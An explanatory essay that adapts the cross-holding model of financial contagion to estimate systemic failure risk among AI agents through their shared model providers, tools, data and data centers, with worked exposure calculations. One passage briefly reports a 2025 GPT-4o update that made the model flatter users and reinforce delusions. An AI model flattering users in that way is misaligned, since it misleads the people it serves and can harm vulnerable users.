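# Estimating systemic failure risk from the shared dependencies of AI agents: what the cross-holding model says about the information needed

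## AI agents, what they run on, and how much must be known to estimate the risk

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps, with limited human involvement. Companies sell agents for uses such as research, customer support, sales and office IT. Most agents send their requests to a model run by another company, which may rent its computers from a third. A fault in any of these services can stop the agents that depend on it or cause them to make errors. Systemic failure risk is the risk that a large part of a population of agents fails together or in quick succession. This risk is hard to estimate because nobody keeps a full record of what each agent relies on.

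Definitions of "agent" vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used products and included a system only if it could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and could change things outside the conversation. It excluded single-purpose products, but the example here is a single-purpose agent that handles refunds for an online retailer, because its daily work is easier to follow.

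### What a refund agent calls

The refund agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how well language models grade the work of agents, follows ordinary steps. It has to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item, confirm eligibility, pay back exactly the authorized amount and reply. If the customer is not eligible, it escalates the case.

Nearly every step depends on something outside the agent. Before each step, the agent sends what it has gathered so far to a model provider, a company that runs an AI model as a service for other products, and the model's answer determines what happens next. The agent's own code runs on a cloud host's machines. Checking an identity and moving money require tool services, such as a payment processor. The order history and the refund policy are data sources. The payment processor may use its own agent to screen for fraud,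 and that agent also has a model provider.

An agent's data sources matter as much as its model. In a worked case in *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer asked for a refund to a Mastercard. The card was valid and on file, so a general check approved the refund. Only the order's payment history showed that the money had come from a gift card, and a rule that consulted this history blocked the refund until the agent redirected it. If that history had contained a wrong entry, the money could have gone to the wrong place even with the model working perfectly.

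The retailer chose only some of these suppliers. HubSpot's Breeze platform, for instance, automatically selects the model for a business that builds its agent there, and Staufer and colleagues found that the platform supports only OpenAI's models. Links further up the chain are even harder to see. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced an agreement to use all the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, alongside capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A retailer whose agent runs on Claude, Anthropic's model, therefore has some exposure to that data center, even though it appears in none of the retailer's own contracts. An agent's upstream set is everything it relies on, directly or through others.

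The outages of September 3, 2026 show how little an outsider can infer about such links. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed that morning. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, remarked that outages are common but that losing all three at once is unusual. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure issue, while SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing center in Memphis and apologized to its "impacted compute partners". Constantin (2026) had reported in June, in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, that Colossus 1 is in Memphis. Claude's errors may therefore be connected to the Memphis outage, but no public information confirms a common cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* left open whether the cause was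 coincidence or an unseen shared dependency.

Besides the obvious case of an outage, a shared dependency can fail in three ways. First, it can keep running but return wrong output. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable and withdrew the update about a week later, after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, cites this as a case where one provider's change reached everyone downstream. Second, an attacker can gain access to the dependency or take control of it. The same report describes a flaw that affected all agents on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have leaked customer records. Security researchers, rather than attackers, have found most of the documented flaws of this kind. Third, a provider can withdraw access by retiring a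 model or pulling it abruptly, and a price rise that the retailer cannot afford has much the same effect.

Trout and colleagues point out an important defense, which is that most application developers keep a backup with a different model provider, ready to take over. This works well against an outage or a withdrawal but much less well against wrong output, because an answer that looks normal triggers no switch. The backup may also share the fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that separately developed models can have vulnerabilities in common, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) treats correlated behavior among agents as a systemic risk separate from reliance on a few cloud and model providers. If both providers rent space in the same data center, a failure there could also disable both.

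### Three measures of the risk

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the possible collapse of a whole financial system or market. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) apply it to AI agents in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* and describe risk in general as an assessment that combines the probability of a harmful event with the extent of its impact. Combining probability and impact in this way gives at least three different numbers for a population of agents.

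Suppose retailers use 1,000 refund agents, and each agent's function is the share of its normal caseload that it completes correctly. If a retailer switches its agent off once function drops below 50%, then 50% is that agent's failure threshold.

- The average loss of function is the share of work that the whole population can expect to lose, counting small losses along with large ones.
- The number of agents that fail is the expected count of agents below their thresholds.
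- The chance that a large share fail together is the probability that, say, 100 or more of the 1,000 are down at the same time.

The same average loss can occur with very different numbers of failed agents. If each of 1,000 agents loses 10% of its function, the average loss is 10% and nobody switches any of them off. If 100 agents lose everything and the other 900 lose nothing, the average loss is again 10%, but 100 agents have failed.

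Two populations of agents can also have the same average number of failures but very different risks of failing all at once. Suppose each of 1,000 agents fails on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, about 10 agents are down on a typical day, and 100 are practically never down on the same day. Now suppose instead that the agents fail only when a provider they all share fails, which happens on one day in a hundred. The average is still 10 per day, but now all 1,000 fail on the same day and none fail on the other 99.

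Insurers care most about that hundredth day. Trout and colleagues report that insurers now exclude large outages at model providers from their policies and cap cover in the tens of millions of dollars. Adding customers does not help them. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) show in a mathematical model that a shared AI model sets a minimum on the losses of a group of agents, however large the group grows. They analyze this common shock, one event that harms many agents at once, separately from contagion, in which harm passes from agent to agent.

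### Direct and ultimate exposure

An agent's direct exposure to a supplier is the share of its function that depends on that supplier without intermediaries. Its ultimate exposure is the total share that depends on the supplier, whether directly or through intermediaries.

A chain of three links shows the difference between direct and ultimate exposure. Suppose the refund agent needs a parcel-tracking service in 20% of its cases, to confirm that the customer has sent the goods back. The tracking service uses a model provider for 50% of its lookups, to read damaged labels, and the model provider handles 10% of its traffic in one data center. If that data center fails, the provider loses 10% of its traffic, the tracking service loses 5% of its lookups (half of 10%), and the refund agent loses 1% of its cases (a fifth of 5%). The agent has no direct exposure to the data center, but its ultimate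 exposure along this chain is 1%.

There may be a second route. Let the refund agent also send 30% of its own cases to the same model provider and the rest to a rival. A table can hold all of this, with one row for each party that relies on others and one column for each party relied upon:

| | Tracking service | Model provider | Data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| Tracking service | 0% | 50% | 0% |
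| Model provider | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Each entry in the table is a direct exposure. The refund agent has no direct exposure to the data center, so its ultimate exposure is the sum of its exposures through indirect routes. The two-link route through the model provider adds 30% of 10%, or 3%, and the three-link route through the tracking service adds the 1% found above. The total is 4%, though the true figure is slightly lower because the sum double-counts the few refunds that would fail on both routes.

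The rule is to multiply the degrees of reliance along each route and then add the results. Reliance is multiplied because each party passes on a loss only in proportion to its own reliance, and the routes are added because each carries a separate part of the loss. This assumes that losses always pass on in proportion. A failure threshold breaks that assumption, because a small drop in function, such as from 51% to 49%, may cause an agent to be switched off.

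Some tables contain loops. Suppose the retailer's agent relies on a payment firm's agent for 10% of its function, and the payment firm's agent relies on the retailer's for 10% of its own. A loss can then travel between them by infinitely many routes, but each extra lap carries only a hundredth as much as the one before, so the retailer's ultimate exposure to the payment firm adds up to about 10.1%. The sum stays finite as long as every party keeps some function that doesn't depend on anyone else in the table. Calculating this sum for every pair of parties turns the table of direct exposures into a table of ultimate exposures. The economists Matthew Elliott, Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson call such a table the dependency matrix in their cross-holding model, which describes cascades of failure among firms that own shares in one another.

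Small direct exposures can add up to a large ultimate one. Suppose every agent relies on 90 other agents for 1% of its function each, and on one data center for another 1%. Each agent's ultimate exposure to the data center, *x*, is the direct 1% plus the 90% of *x* that comes through the other agents. So *x* = 0.01 + 0.9*x*, which gives *x* = 10%. An estimate based only on the agent's own row of the table would be too low by a factor of ten.

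### Four levels of information

The error in an estimate depends on how much of the table the estimator can see. We can distinguish four levels of access, each harder to obtain than the last.

1. System totals. The estimator knows roughly how many agents are in use and what share of their requests goes to each model provider or cloud host, but not which agent uses which.
2. Each agent's direct dependencies. For every agent there is a list of the suppliers it calls and how heavily it leans on each. The list stops at the first link, so the refund agent's entry shows the tracking service and not the data center.
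3. Full upstream tracing for some agents. For a sample, the estimator follows every dependency to its end and recovers the whole upstream set. The rest of the population stays dark.
4. The complete weighted map with failure thresholds. The estimator has every entry in the table, for agents and suppliers alike, plus the level of function at which each one fails.

Even the easiest of these to collect is mostly missing. Trout and colleagues say that insurers need to know what percentage of agents rely on the same three model providers, the same cloud hosts, or the same tools and data sources, and that nobody tracks these figures systematically. Their list also includes the network of links between agents and the traffic through it, which is close to the complete map.

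A retailer could list its direct dependencies in an afternoon, but tracing those further upstream requires the cooperation of suppliers, who may not know them either. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which discusses how regulators should treat AI in firms' critical services, argues that a sector built on a handful of external models has a shared dependency that individual firms "cannot see from their own vantage point". A complete map would require nearly every party to disclose what it relies on and how close it is to failure.

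If every direct exposure is small, is any incomplete map of the dependencies useless for estimating systemic failure risk? That condition is hard to meet. An agent that sends every request to a single model, with no backup, has a direct exposure of 100%, and anyone can see the danger from its supplier list. But when every direct exposure is small, there is reason for pessimism. The exposure that matters may have built up over thousands of routes, each too small to notice, and an incomplete map could miss much of it.

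The case is weaker than it looks for at least one of the three measures. Suppose an estimator gets every agent's ultimate exposure wrong by two percentage points, too high for half of them and too low for the other half. If losses pass on in proportion, the estimated average loss of function is still correct because the errors cancel. The estimated number of failed agents may still be wrong, since two points can move an agent across its threshold. If many agents are close to their thresholds, these small errors can determine whether the estimate shows them all failing on the same day.

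## How the cross-holding model turns exposures into cascades

In the cross-holding model, a firm that fails suffers an extra loss, part of which falls on the firms that own shares in it. That loss can make an owner fail too, and a series of failures caused this way is a cascade. The size of a cascade depends on who owns whom. Elliott, Golub and Jackson (2014) show in *Financial Networks and Contagion* that spreading ownership over more firms at first makes large cascades possible, but past a certain point each owner's exposure is too small for a single failure to spread.

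Researchers still build on the model. *Characterization of Invariance, Periodic Solutions and Optimization of Dynamic Financial Networks* (2025), for instance, extends it to firms whose values change over time.

### Assets, shares and ultimate exposure

The model starts with assets, such as projects that earn money. The list *p* gives the value of each asset. In the table *D*, the entry *D*ᵢₖ is the share of asset *k* that firm *i* owns directly. In the simplest case, each firm owns one asset outright, and *D* drops out of the equations.

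Firms also own parts of one another. In Elliott, Golub and Jackson (2012), an earlier version of the same paper, each entry *C*ᵢⱼ of a table *C* is the fraction of firm *j* that firm *i* owns. Outside shareholders own the rest of each firm, and the model assumes that this share is always greater than zero. Another table, *Ĉ*, has each firm's outside share on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Take two firms, each of which owns half of the other. Outside shareholders own the remaining half of each. Firm 1's asset is worth 30 and firm 2's is worth 80. A firm's book value, *V*, is the value of its assets plus the value of its shares in other firms:

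*V* = *Dp* + *CV*

*V* appears on both sides because each firm's book value depends on the other's. Firm 1's book value is 30 plus half of firm 2's, and firm 2's is 80 plus half of firm 1's. Solving the two equations gives 93.3 and 126.7. These add up to 220, twice what the assets are worth, because a dollar of firm 1's assets also counts partly on firm 2's books, and then partly on firm 1's again.

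To get rid of the double counting, the model counts only the value that belongs to outside shareholders. They own half of each firm, so the two firms have market values, *v*, of 46.7 and 63.3. These add up to 110, the true value of the assets. The general formula is:

*v* = *ĈV* = *Ĉ*(*I* − *C*)⁻¹*Dp* = *ADp*

Here *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse (*I* − *C*)⁻¹ adds up the routes of every length by which value can pass from firm to firm. Multiplying by *Ĉ* keeps only the part that outside shareholders receive. The dependency matrix is *A* = *Ĉ*(*I* − *C*)⁻¹, and its entry *A*ᵢⱼ is firm *i*'s ultimate exposure to the assets of firm *j*.

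Following a dollar that firm 1 earns is an easy way to calculate *A* for two firms. Firm 1's outside shareholders keep 50 cents and firm 2 gets the other 50. Firm 2's outside shareholders keep half of that, and the remaining 25 cents return to firm 1, where they are split in the same way. Firm 1's outside shareholders therefore receive 50 cents, then 12.5, then about 3, and so on, which adds up to two thirds of a dollar. Firm 2's outside shareholders receive the other third.

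The same reasoning explains why each column of *A* sums to one. Column *j* shows where a dollar earned by firm *j* ends up. Every firm has outside shareholders, so some of the money leaves the system at each step. All of it eventually reaches outside shareholders, so the shares in the column add up to 100%. Elliott and colleagues compare the matrix to the economist Wassily Leontief's input-output analysis, which traces how industries depend on one another's products.

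### How a 10% holding becomes a 66% exposure

Elliott, Golub and Jackson (2014), in the *Online Appendix* to their paper, give an example with three firms. Each column of this table shows who owns one of them:

| Owner | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Firm 2 | 85% | 0% | 10% |
| Firm 3 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside shareholders | 5% | 25% | 15% |

The dependency matrix for the same firms looks very different:

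| Ultimate exposure of | Firm 1's assets | Firm 2's assets | Firm 3's assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 18% | 13% | 15% |
| Firm 2 | 77% | 83% | 66% |
| Firm 3 | 5% | 4% | 19% |

Firm 2 owns only 10% of firm 3, but its ultimate exposure to firm 3's assets is 66% because it also owns 85% of firm 1, which owns 75% of firm 3. Suppose firm 3 earns a dollar. Ten cents go directly to firm 2 and 75 cents go to firm 1, which passes about 64 of them to firm 2, bringing firm 2's total to about 74 cents. Firm 2's outside shareholders keep a quarter of that, and the rest goes back to firm 1, which again passes 85% to firm 2.

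The money keeps circulating, and each time it reaches firm 2, the outside shareholders take a quarter of it. Very little leaves through firm 1, which is almost a pure holding company with only 5% in outside hands. In total, $2.63 passes through firm 2's books for every dollar that firm 3 earned, so firm 2's outside shareholders receive a quarter of that, or 66 cents.

This example contains some very large holdings. Small exposures can also add up to a large one, as in the earlier data center example, but Elliott and colleagues prove a limit for share ownership. When outside shareholders own the same fraction of every firm, a firm's ultimate exposure to another never exceeds its largest direct holding in any firm. So if no firm owns more than 1% of another, no firm's ultimate exposure to another can exceed 1%, however many routes connect them.

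Without equal outside shares, the limit can fail badly. In an extreme example that is not in the paper, one of 100 firms, the collector, owns 1% of each of the other 99. Those 99 firms also own about 1% of one another, and outside shareholders own just 0.1% of each. No firm in the system owns any part of the collector. A dollar earned by one of the 99 firms circulates among them until it reaches either their outside shareholders or the collector. At each step the collector receives ten times as much as those outside shareholders, so the collector's own shareholders end up with about 91 cents. The collector's ultimate exposure to each firm is therefore about 91%, even though its direct exposure is only 1%.

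An estimator could notice this danger from one number per firm, its outside share, without a full map of who owns whom. Unlike the shares in a firm, which can't add up to more than 100%, reliance on a supplier has no such limit, so a thousand agents can each depend entirely on the same model.

### Thresholds, failure costs and waves

Elliott and colleagues show that if firms never failed, one could replace all the cross-holdings with suitable direct shares of the assets and leave every firm with the same value at any asset prices. This equivalence no longer holds when firms can fail.

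A firm fails when its market value drops below its failure threshold. It then suffers a failure cost, a sudden loss on top of the drop that caused the failure. For example, an airline that can't pay for fuel has to ground its planes and loses bookings. Bankruptcy brings legal costs, and a downgraded firm has to pay more to borrow. Elliott and colleagues cite an estimate that default costs a firm 21.7% of the market value of its assets on average, though with wide variation. The published version of their model also lets the failure cost depend on asset prices, as when a firm has to sell its asset in a hurry at a reduced price.

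With failure costs, the equation for market values becomes:

*v* = *A*(*Dp* − *b*(*v*))

The list *b*(*v*) contains the failure cost *β*ᵢ of every firm below its threshold and zero for every other firm. The model subtracts these costs from the failed firms' assets, and *A* spreads the loss the same way it spreads the value of assets. When firm *j* fails, firm *i* loses *A*ᵢⱼ*β*ⱼ.

To find out who fails, Elliott and colleagues use a simple algorithm:

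1. Assume that no firm has failed and calculate all the market values.
2. List every firm whose value is below its threshold.
3. Subtract the failure costs of all the firms on the list and calculate the market values again.
4. If more firms are now below their thresholds, add them to the list and go back to step 3. Otherwise stop.

Each round adds one wave of failures. The procedure must end because the number of firms is finite, and the final list is the smallest set of failures that satisfies the equation.

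To run it on the two firms from before, we give each a failure threshold of 50 and a failure cost of 50, as in the paper's two-firm example, and keep the asset values of 30 and 80.

| | Firm 1's value | Firm 2's value |
|---|---|---|
| Before any failure | 46.7 | 63.3 |
| After firm 1's failure cost | 13.3 | 46.7 |
| After both failure costs | −3.3 | 13.3 |

Firm 1 starts below 50, so it fails in the first wave. Firm 2 has slack of 13.3, slack being the distance between a firm's present value and its threshold. But firm 2 bears a third of firm 1's failure cost, or 16.7, which takes it down to 46.7, and it fails in the second wave. (The final value of firm 1 is negative because its failure cost is greater than its asset is worth. With limited liability, the loss would stop at the value of the firm.)

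Now suppose that firm 1's asset is worth 36 instead of 30. Firm 1 is then worth 50.7 and neither firm fails. That difference of 6 determines whether the two firms are together worth 116 or 10. Someone who knew the entire network of ownership would still miss both failures if they estimated the value of firm 1's asset a little too high.

Waves of failure can be just as sensitive with more firms. Elliott and colleagues point out that firms with similar assets tend to approach their failure thresholds together, so fairly small changes in asset prices can drastically change which firms fail and when. In their illustration, which uses rough data on debts among six European countries, Greece fails alone when the failure threshold is 93% of 2008 values, but all six countries fail when it is 93.5%.

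The European case involves debt, which does not work quite like shares. A lender loses nothing when a borrower's assets fall slightly, as long as the borrower can still pay in full. Elliott and colleagues therefore apply the model only to borrowers that can no longer pay in full. Below that point, lenders' losses grow roughly in proportion to the borrower's. The model's failure threshold is a still lower point, where orderly write-downs give way to a disorderly default.

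### When several outcomes fit the same facts

The equation for *v* can have more than one solution, because the firms' values and failures depend on each other. Suppose both firms in the example have assets worth 60. If neither fails, each is worth 60, which is above the threshold of 50. If both fail, each has 10 left after its failure cost, which is below the threshold. Both outcomes are therefore consistent with the same assets, shares and thresholds.

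Each firm's survival depends on the other's. If firm 2 failed, firm 1's value would drop to 43.3 and it would fail too. A firm's failure can also be self-fulfilling even if the other firm survives, as in a bank run. If each firm's assets were worth 70, firm 1 could survive firm 2's failure. But if investors treated firm 1 as failed and so triggered its failure cost, its value would fall to 36.7 and it would fail.

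Elliott and colleagues mostly study the outcome with the fewest failures, which the algorithm finds. The firms that fail in it also fail in every other outcome, so these failures don't depend on anyone's expectations. Running the algorithm in reverse, starting with all firms failed and removing those that would survive, gives the outcome with the most failures.

Arranging holdings to make the best outcome safer can cause more failures in the worst outcome. Suppose firms arrange their holdings so that asset prices can fall as far as possible before any firm fails. Every firm must then be equally far from its failure threshold in percentage terms, since otherwise a weaker firm would fail sooner. Elliott and colleagues prove that if it is possible for all firms to fail together, and failure costs are the same proportion of each firm's direct assets, then all of them do fail in the worst outcome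 under this arrangement. This happens because spreading the slack equally leaves no firm strong enough to survive a general collapse.

### Why the danger peaks in the middle

Two features of the ownership network, integration and diversification, affect cascades differently. Integration is how much of each firm is owned by other firms in the system. Diversification is the number of firms that share this ownership. If other firms raise their combined stake in a firm from 30% to 50%, integration goes up. If ten firms instead of two hold that 50%, diversification goes up and integration stays the same.

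Elliott and colleagues identify three conditions for a widespread cascade. Some firm has to fail first. Other firms have to be exposed enough to that failure to fail as well. And the network has to connect enough firms for the failures to spread beyond a small part of it.

More integration makes a first failure less likely, because each firm depends less on its own assets, but it makes firms more exposed to one another once one has failed. Whenever firms trade holdings at fair market prices in a way that makes each of them more exposed to the others, every firm that failed in the cascade before the trade also fails after it. Integration can therefore help only by preventing a cascade from starting. But for the firm closest to failure, any fair trade that changes its exposures makes it more likely to fail at some asset prices near its previous failure point.

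Diversification has a different pair of effects. When each firm has very few links, the network consists of small separate groups, and a failure can't spread beyond its own group. Adding links joins the groups, but it also weakens each link because the same total ownership is divided among more holders. Eventually no firm is exposed enough to any other for one failure to cause a second. Cascades are largest in between, when the network is connected and the individual links are still strong.

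### How many links are dangerous

To measure these effects, Elliott and colleagues simulated 100 firms, each with its own asset worth 1. They placed ownership links between firms at random. Other firms owned a fraction *c* of each firm, split equally among its owners. In each run, they reduced the value of one randomly chosen asset to zero and counted the failures in the best outcome. They did 1,000 runs for every setting and have published the code.

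In the main case, other firms own half of each firm (*c* = 0.5), and a firm fails if it drops below 93% of its initial value. In the text of the 2012 version, cascades are small (fewer than 20% of firms fail) up to about 3 links per firm, large from about 5 to 15, and then decline. These numbers seem to come from a chart axis on which each unit is a third of a link. If so, cascades are small up to about 1 link per firm and large from about 1.7 to 5.

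Other results in the same work support the conversion. In a simulation with separate sectors, firms with 3 or 5 links suffer more contagion than firms with 7 or 9, as long as the sectors are well connected. In the *Online Appendix*, which uses slightly different settings, 50 to 85 of the 100 firms fail on average in networks with only 1.5 to 2 links per firm.

A mathematical result supports this. Elliott and colleagues consider very large networks in which every firm has nearly the same number of links, *d*, and ask when the failure of one asset will bring down a share of firms that stays above zero however large the network grows. We can see roughly where the answer comes from by looking at a firm that owns part of the failed one. It owns *c*/*d* of the failed firm, and its outside shareholders bear a fraction 1 − *c* of the resulting loss. If the failure destroys one unit of value, the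 firm's market value therefore falls by at least *c*(1 − *c*)/*d*, and by at most *c*/*d* because of the limit on ultimate exposures described above.

The proposition compares these two amounts with the firms' slack:

- With less than one link per firm, the network is in small pieces and no large cascade can happen.
- With at least one link, a large cascade does happen if *c*(1 − *c*)/*d* is at least as large as the slack, because every firm that owns part of a failed one then fails too.
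- If *c*/*d* is no larger than the slack, the first failure does not cause a second.

For the simulated case, with *c* = 0.5 and slack of 0.07, the proposition implies that large cascades are possible from 1 to 3 links and impossible from 8 links on, but it gives no answer in between. The simulated range of 1.7 to 5 links fits this well, whereas a range of 5 to 15 would not. The match is only approximate because the simulations use 100 firms with varying numbers of links, while the proposition concerns very large, regular networks.

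Integration also has a dangerous middle range. The product *c*(1 − *c*) is small when *c* is close to 0 or 1, and if it is smaller than the slack, no number of links will produce a large cascade. With slack of 0.07, a large cascade is possible only if *c* is between about 8% and 92%. The product is never greater than 0.25, so in this kind of network the loss of a single asset can't cause a large cascade if every firm's slack is more than a quarter of its initial value.

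In the simulations, too, raising *c* from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the number of failures at every level of diversification, and so did raising the failure threshold. At very high levels of integration, first failures became rarer because each firm then owned roughly a share of the whole market, so losing its own asset barely reduced its value.

This result is fairly reassuring for a population in which every direct exposure is small. Suppose 50 firms each own 1% of every firm, and each firm's slack is 7%. One failure then costs any other firm at most 1%, so it takes at least eight failures to bring down a previously healthy firm. An estimator could establish this from the size of the largest holdings, the outside shares and the slack, without knowing who owns whom. But the result only covers one asset failing by itself, and it assumes that outside shareholders own the same fraction of every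 firm.

The size of the simulated cascades also depends on the harsh assumption that a firm loses its entire value when it fails. If the loss were instead the average default cost of 21.7%, a failed firm would pass on a failure cost of only about 5.4% of its value (0.217 × 0.25), even with a single owner inside the system. This is less than the 7% slack, so the failure cost could continue the cascade only in combination with other losses.

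The danger zone may have less clear boundaries in other models. *Systemic Greeks* (2018) simulated 60 firms that hold one another's debt. When these debts were large, the total impact of a drop in asset prices also rose and then fell as firms became more connected. But the simulations showed no clearly defined range of dangerous networks, and diversification reduced contagion but never eliminated it.

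### Uneven networks and correlated assets

Real financial networks are less regular than these. Lending between banks, for example, tends to have a core of large banks surrounded by many small ones. Elliott and colleagues simulated such a network with 10 large firms that all own parts of one another and 90 small firms, each linked to one of the large ones. A large firm's assets were worth eight times those of a small firm, and the failure threshold was very high, at 98% of initial value.

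When a large firm failed, the damage stayed mostly among the small firms around it until the large firms owned about 29% of one another. Above that level, the failure began to spread to other large firms and from them to much of the network. When a small firm failed, cascades grew as the large firms' ownership of one another rose to about 25%, then shrank as it rose further, because a large firm with big stakes in other large firms is less sensitive to the failure of a small one.

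Dividing the network into sectors can contain a cascade, but the separation needed depends on the number of links. In the simulation with ten sectors of ten firms each, firms with 3 or 5 links suffered less contagion than firms with 7 or 9 only when at least 95% of links stayed within a sector. When a few firms have far more links than the rest, the average cascade can be smaller, but the failure of one of those firms causes a larger cascade. For estimating risk in such a network, knowing which firms have the most links is more useful than knowing the average number of links.

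All of these simulations begin with the failure of a single firm's asset. Elliott and colleagues also simulated several assets losing value together. They reduced the value of one firm's asset by between 5% and 20%, and gave each of the other firms the same loss with a probability that they varied from 0 to 1. The firms had an average of 3 links, other firms owned 40% of each firm, and a firm failed if its value fell below 95% of its initial level.

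In this setting, a firm whose asset alone falls by 5% would typically lose only about 3% of its value, because the shareholders of other firms bear the rest, so it would survive. If the firms in which it owns shares suffer the same loss, it also bears part of their losses, which uses up its remaining slack. The number of failures rose abruptly as the correlation increased. Even a low correlation could make the outcome of a fairly small shock highly uncertain, and very many firms often failed.

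In a further test, each firm held its own asset and a position in one common asset. The position could be negative, meaning the firm would gain if the common asset lost value. Larger positions made the system much more fragile, and past a certain size, a 5% fall in the common asset was enough to cause large cascades. With a 20% fall, however, larger positions reduced the damage, because the firms with negative positions gained enough to survive and to support the firms that owned shares in them. Whether firms with similar positions tended to own one another made little difference in these simulations compared with the size of the positions.

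## From shares in firms to agents' reliance on models, tools and data

No published work seems to apply the full cross-holding model to AI agents. Nagaraj and Lee come close in that they go through the concepts of bank regulation and ask which still hold for agents, but they start from capital rules rather than cross-holdings. The translation below is therefore new, as are the short calculations that go with it.

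| Cross-holding model | Population of agents |
|---|---|
| Primitive asset | A model, data source or data center, treated as relying on nothing else in the table |
| Firm | An agent or a tool service |
| Share that one firm owns of another | Share of an agent's work that depends on another agent or tool service |
| Market value | Function, the share of normal work completed correctly |
| Failure threshold | The lowest level of function at which the operator keeps the agent running |
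| Failure cost | Extra damage on failing, such as halted queues and corrupted records |

A whole model provider may be too large a unit to treat as one asset. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 serious incidents on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models for customers. Of these, 150 affected a single endpoint, the address through which customers reach one deployed model. A table that treats each company as one asset would therefore overstate how much fails in a typical incident. Company-wide faults also happen, so they need their own entry.

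The failure cost works much as it does for firms. Suppose a refund agent loses 51% of its function and the retailer switches it off because it has fallen below a 50% threshold. The failure cost is the remaining 49%, which is now lost too. For a warehouse agent that relies on the refund agent for 40% of its work, the switch-off raises the loss of function from about 20% to 40%. Stopping the refund agent halfway through a case may also leave an order marked "refunded" although no money has moved, and someone then has to find and correct the record.

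Slack carries over to agents less well. A bank's slack is mostly capital, and a dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of loss, whatever its source. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no such all-purpose reserve. An operator can have people review risky actions, or make actions reversible, but spare review capacity can't undo a payment. An agent may therefore have plenty of slack against one kind of fault and none against another.

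### Why more customers do not mean smaller losses

Investors in a firm divide its losses. If the firm loses a dollar of value, an owner of 10% loses ten cents. When more investors share the firm, each has less to lose. Customers who rely on a service don't divide the loss when it fails. If a model provider goes down, every customer without a backup loses all the work it sends there, however many other customers the provider has.

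In the table of cross-holdings, column *j* lists the share of firm *j* that each owner holds, so the column can't total more than 100%. In the corresponding table for agents, *W*, the entry *W*ᵢⱼ is the share of agent *i*'s work that goes through service *j*. If we assign each piece of work to a single service, each row of *W* can't total more than 100%, but a column can.

Let *d* list each party's direct reliance on one provider. The ultimate exposures *u* are then the direct reliance plus whatever comes through other services:

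*u* = *d* + *Wu*, so *u* = (*I* − *W*)⁻¹*d*

The inverse adds up the routes of every length, as before. The factor *Ĉ*, which removed the double counting of dollars, has no counterpart here. Counting only agents that serve end users avoids counting the same lost refund at both the tool and the agent.

The change has a large effect on the average loss. In the cross-holding model, as long as no firm fails, a one-dollar fall in an asset costs outside shareholders one dollar in total, so the total loss can be calculated from the fall in asset values without a map of the network. For agents, the total loss is the sum of all their ultimate exposures. If 1,000 agents each rely on a provider for 62% of their work, the work lost in an outage is equivalent to that of 620 agents. With 10,000 such agents, it is equivalent to that of 6,200.

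The result about diversification also has to be restated for agents. Cross-holding cascades die out when each firm has many owners, but a tool service with many customers offers no such protection. Spreading each agent's work over many suppliers can help, provided the agent can carry on when one of them stops.

Hidden exposure still has an upper limit, though a looser one than for firms. Suppose no party in the table sends more than a fraction *c* of its work through other agents and tools, and no party's direct reliance on the provider exceeds *d*ₘₐₓ. The most exposed party then has an exposure of at most *d*ₘₐₓ plus *c* times its own exposure, so its exposure cannot exceed *d*ₘₐₓ/(1 − *c*). If *c* is 50%, no ultimate exposure can be more than twice the largest direct one. If *c* is 90%, it can be ten times as large, as in the earlier data center example with 1% direct exposures. Tiny direct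 exposures can therefore hide a large risk only if agents do most of their work through one another.

### From a 5% contract to a 62% exposure

The limit is of little use when some tools run entirely on one provider, because *d*ₘₐₓ is then 100%. Suppose an agent sends 5% of its work directly to provider P and 19% through each of five tools. Three of the tools run wholly on P, and the other two don't use it at all. The agent's ultimate exposure to P is:

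0.05 + 3 × 0.19 = 0.62

A retailer that checked only its own contract with P would estimate the agent's exposure to P at 5%. But a complete outage at P would leave the agent with 38% of its function, so it would fail if its threshold is 50%. If one tool used another provider, leaving only two on P, the exposure would be 43% and the agent would keep running at 57%.

This network could not arise from ownership, because three firms can't each own all of P. It requires only that several suppliers make the same choice, without any loops or long chains. To find the 62%, the estimator has to ask the supplier of each of the five tools one question, and can ignore the tools' other customers. If a tool relies on further tools, the estimator has to ask their suppliers the same question.

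### Needing several things at once

Agents often need several suppliers for the same case, rather than the one assumed so far, so their rows can add up to more than 100%. The refund agent described earlier sent every case to one of two model providers, and 20% of its cases also needed a parcel-tracking service, which brought its row to 120%. An agent that needs a model, a payment tool and an order database for every case has a row of 300%.

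Economists call inputs complements when a producer needs all of them, and substitutes when one can replace another. If each input works 99% of the time and fails independently of the others, three complements all work at once about 97% of the time, and at least one of two substitutes works 99.99% of the time.

A shared cause of failure makes an agent with substitutes less reliable and an agent with complements more reliable. Suppose the services all depend on one data center and only fail together. The agent with two substitutes now works 99% of the time, down from 99.99%, because its backup fails whenever the first service does. The agent with three complements also works 99% of the time, up from 97%, because its services no longer fail at separate times. Operators who put everything in one place can therefore make their own agents more reliable while making it more likely that many agents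 fail together.

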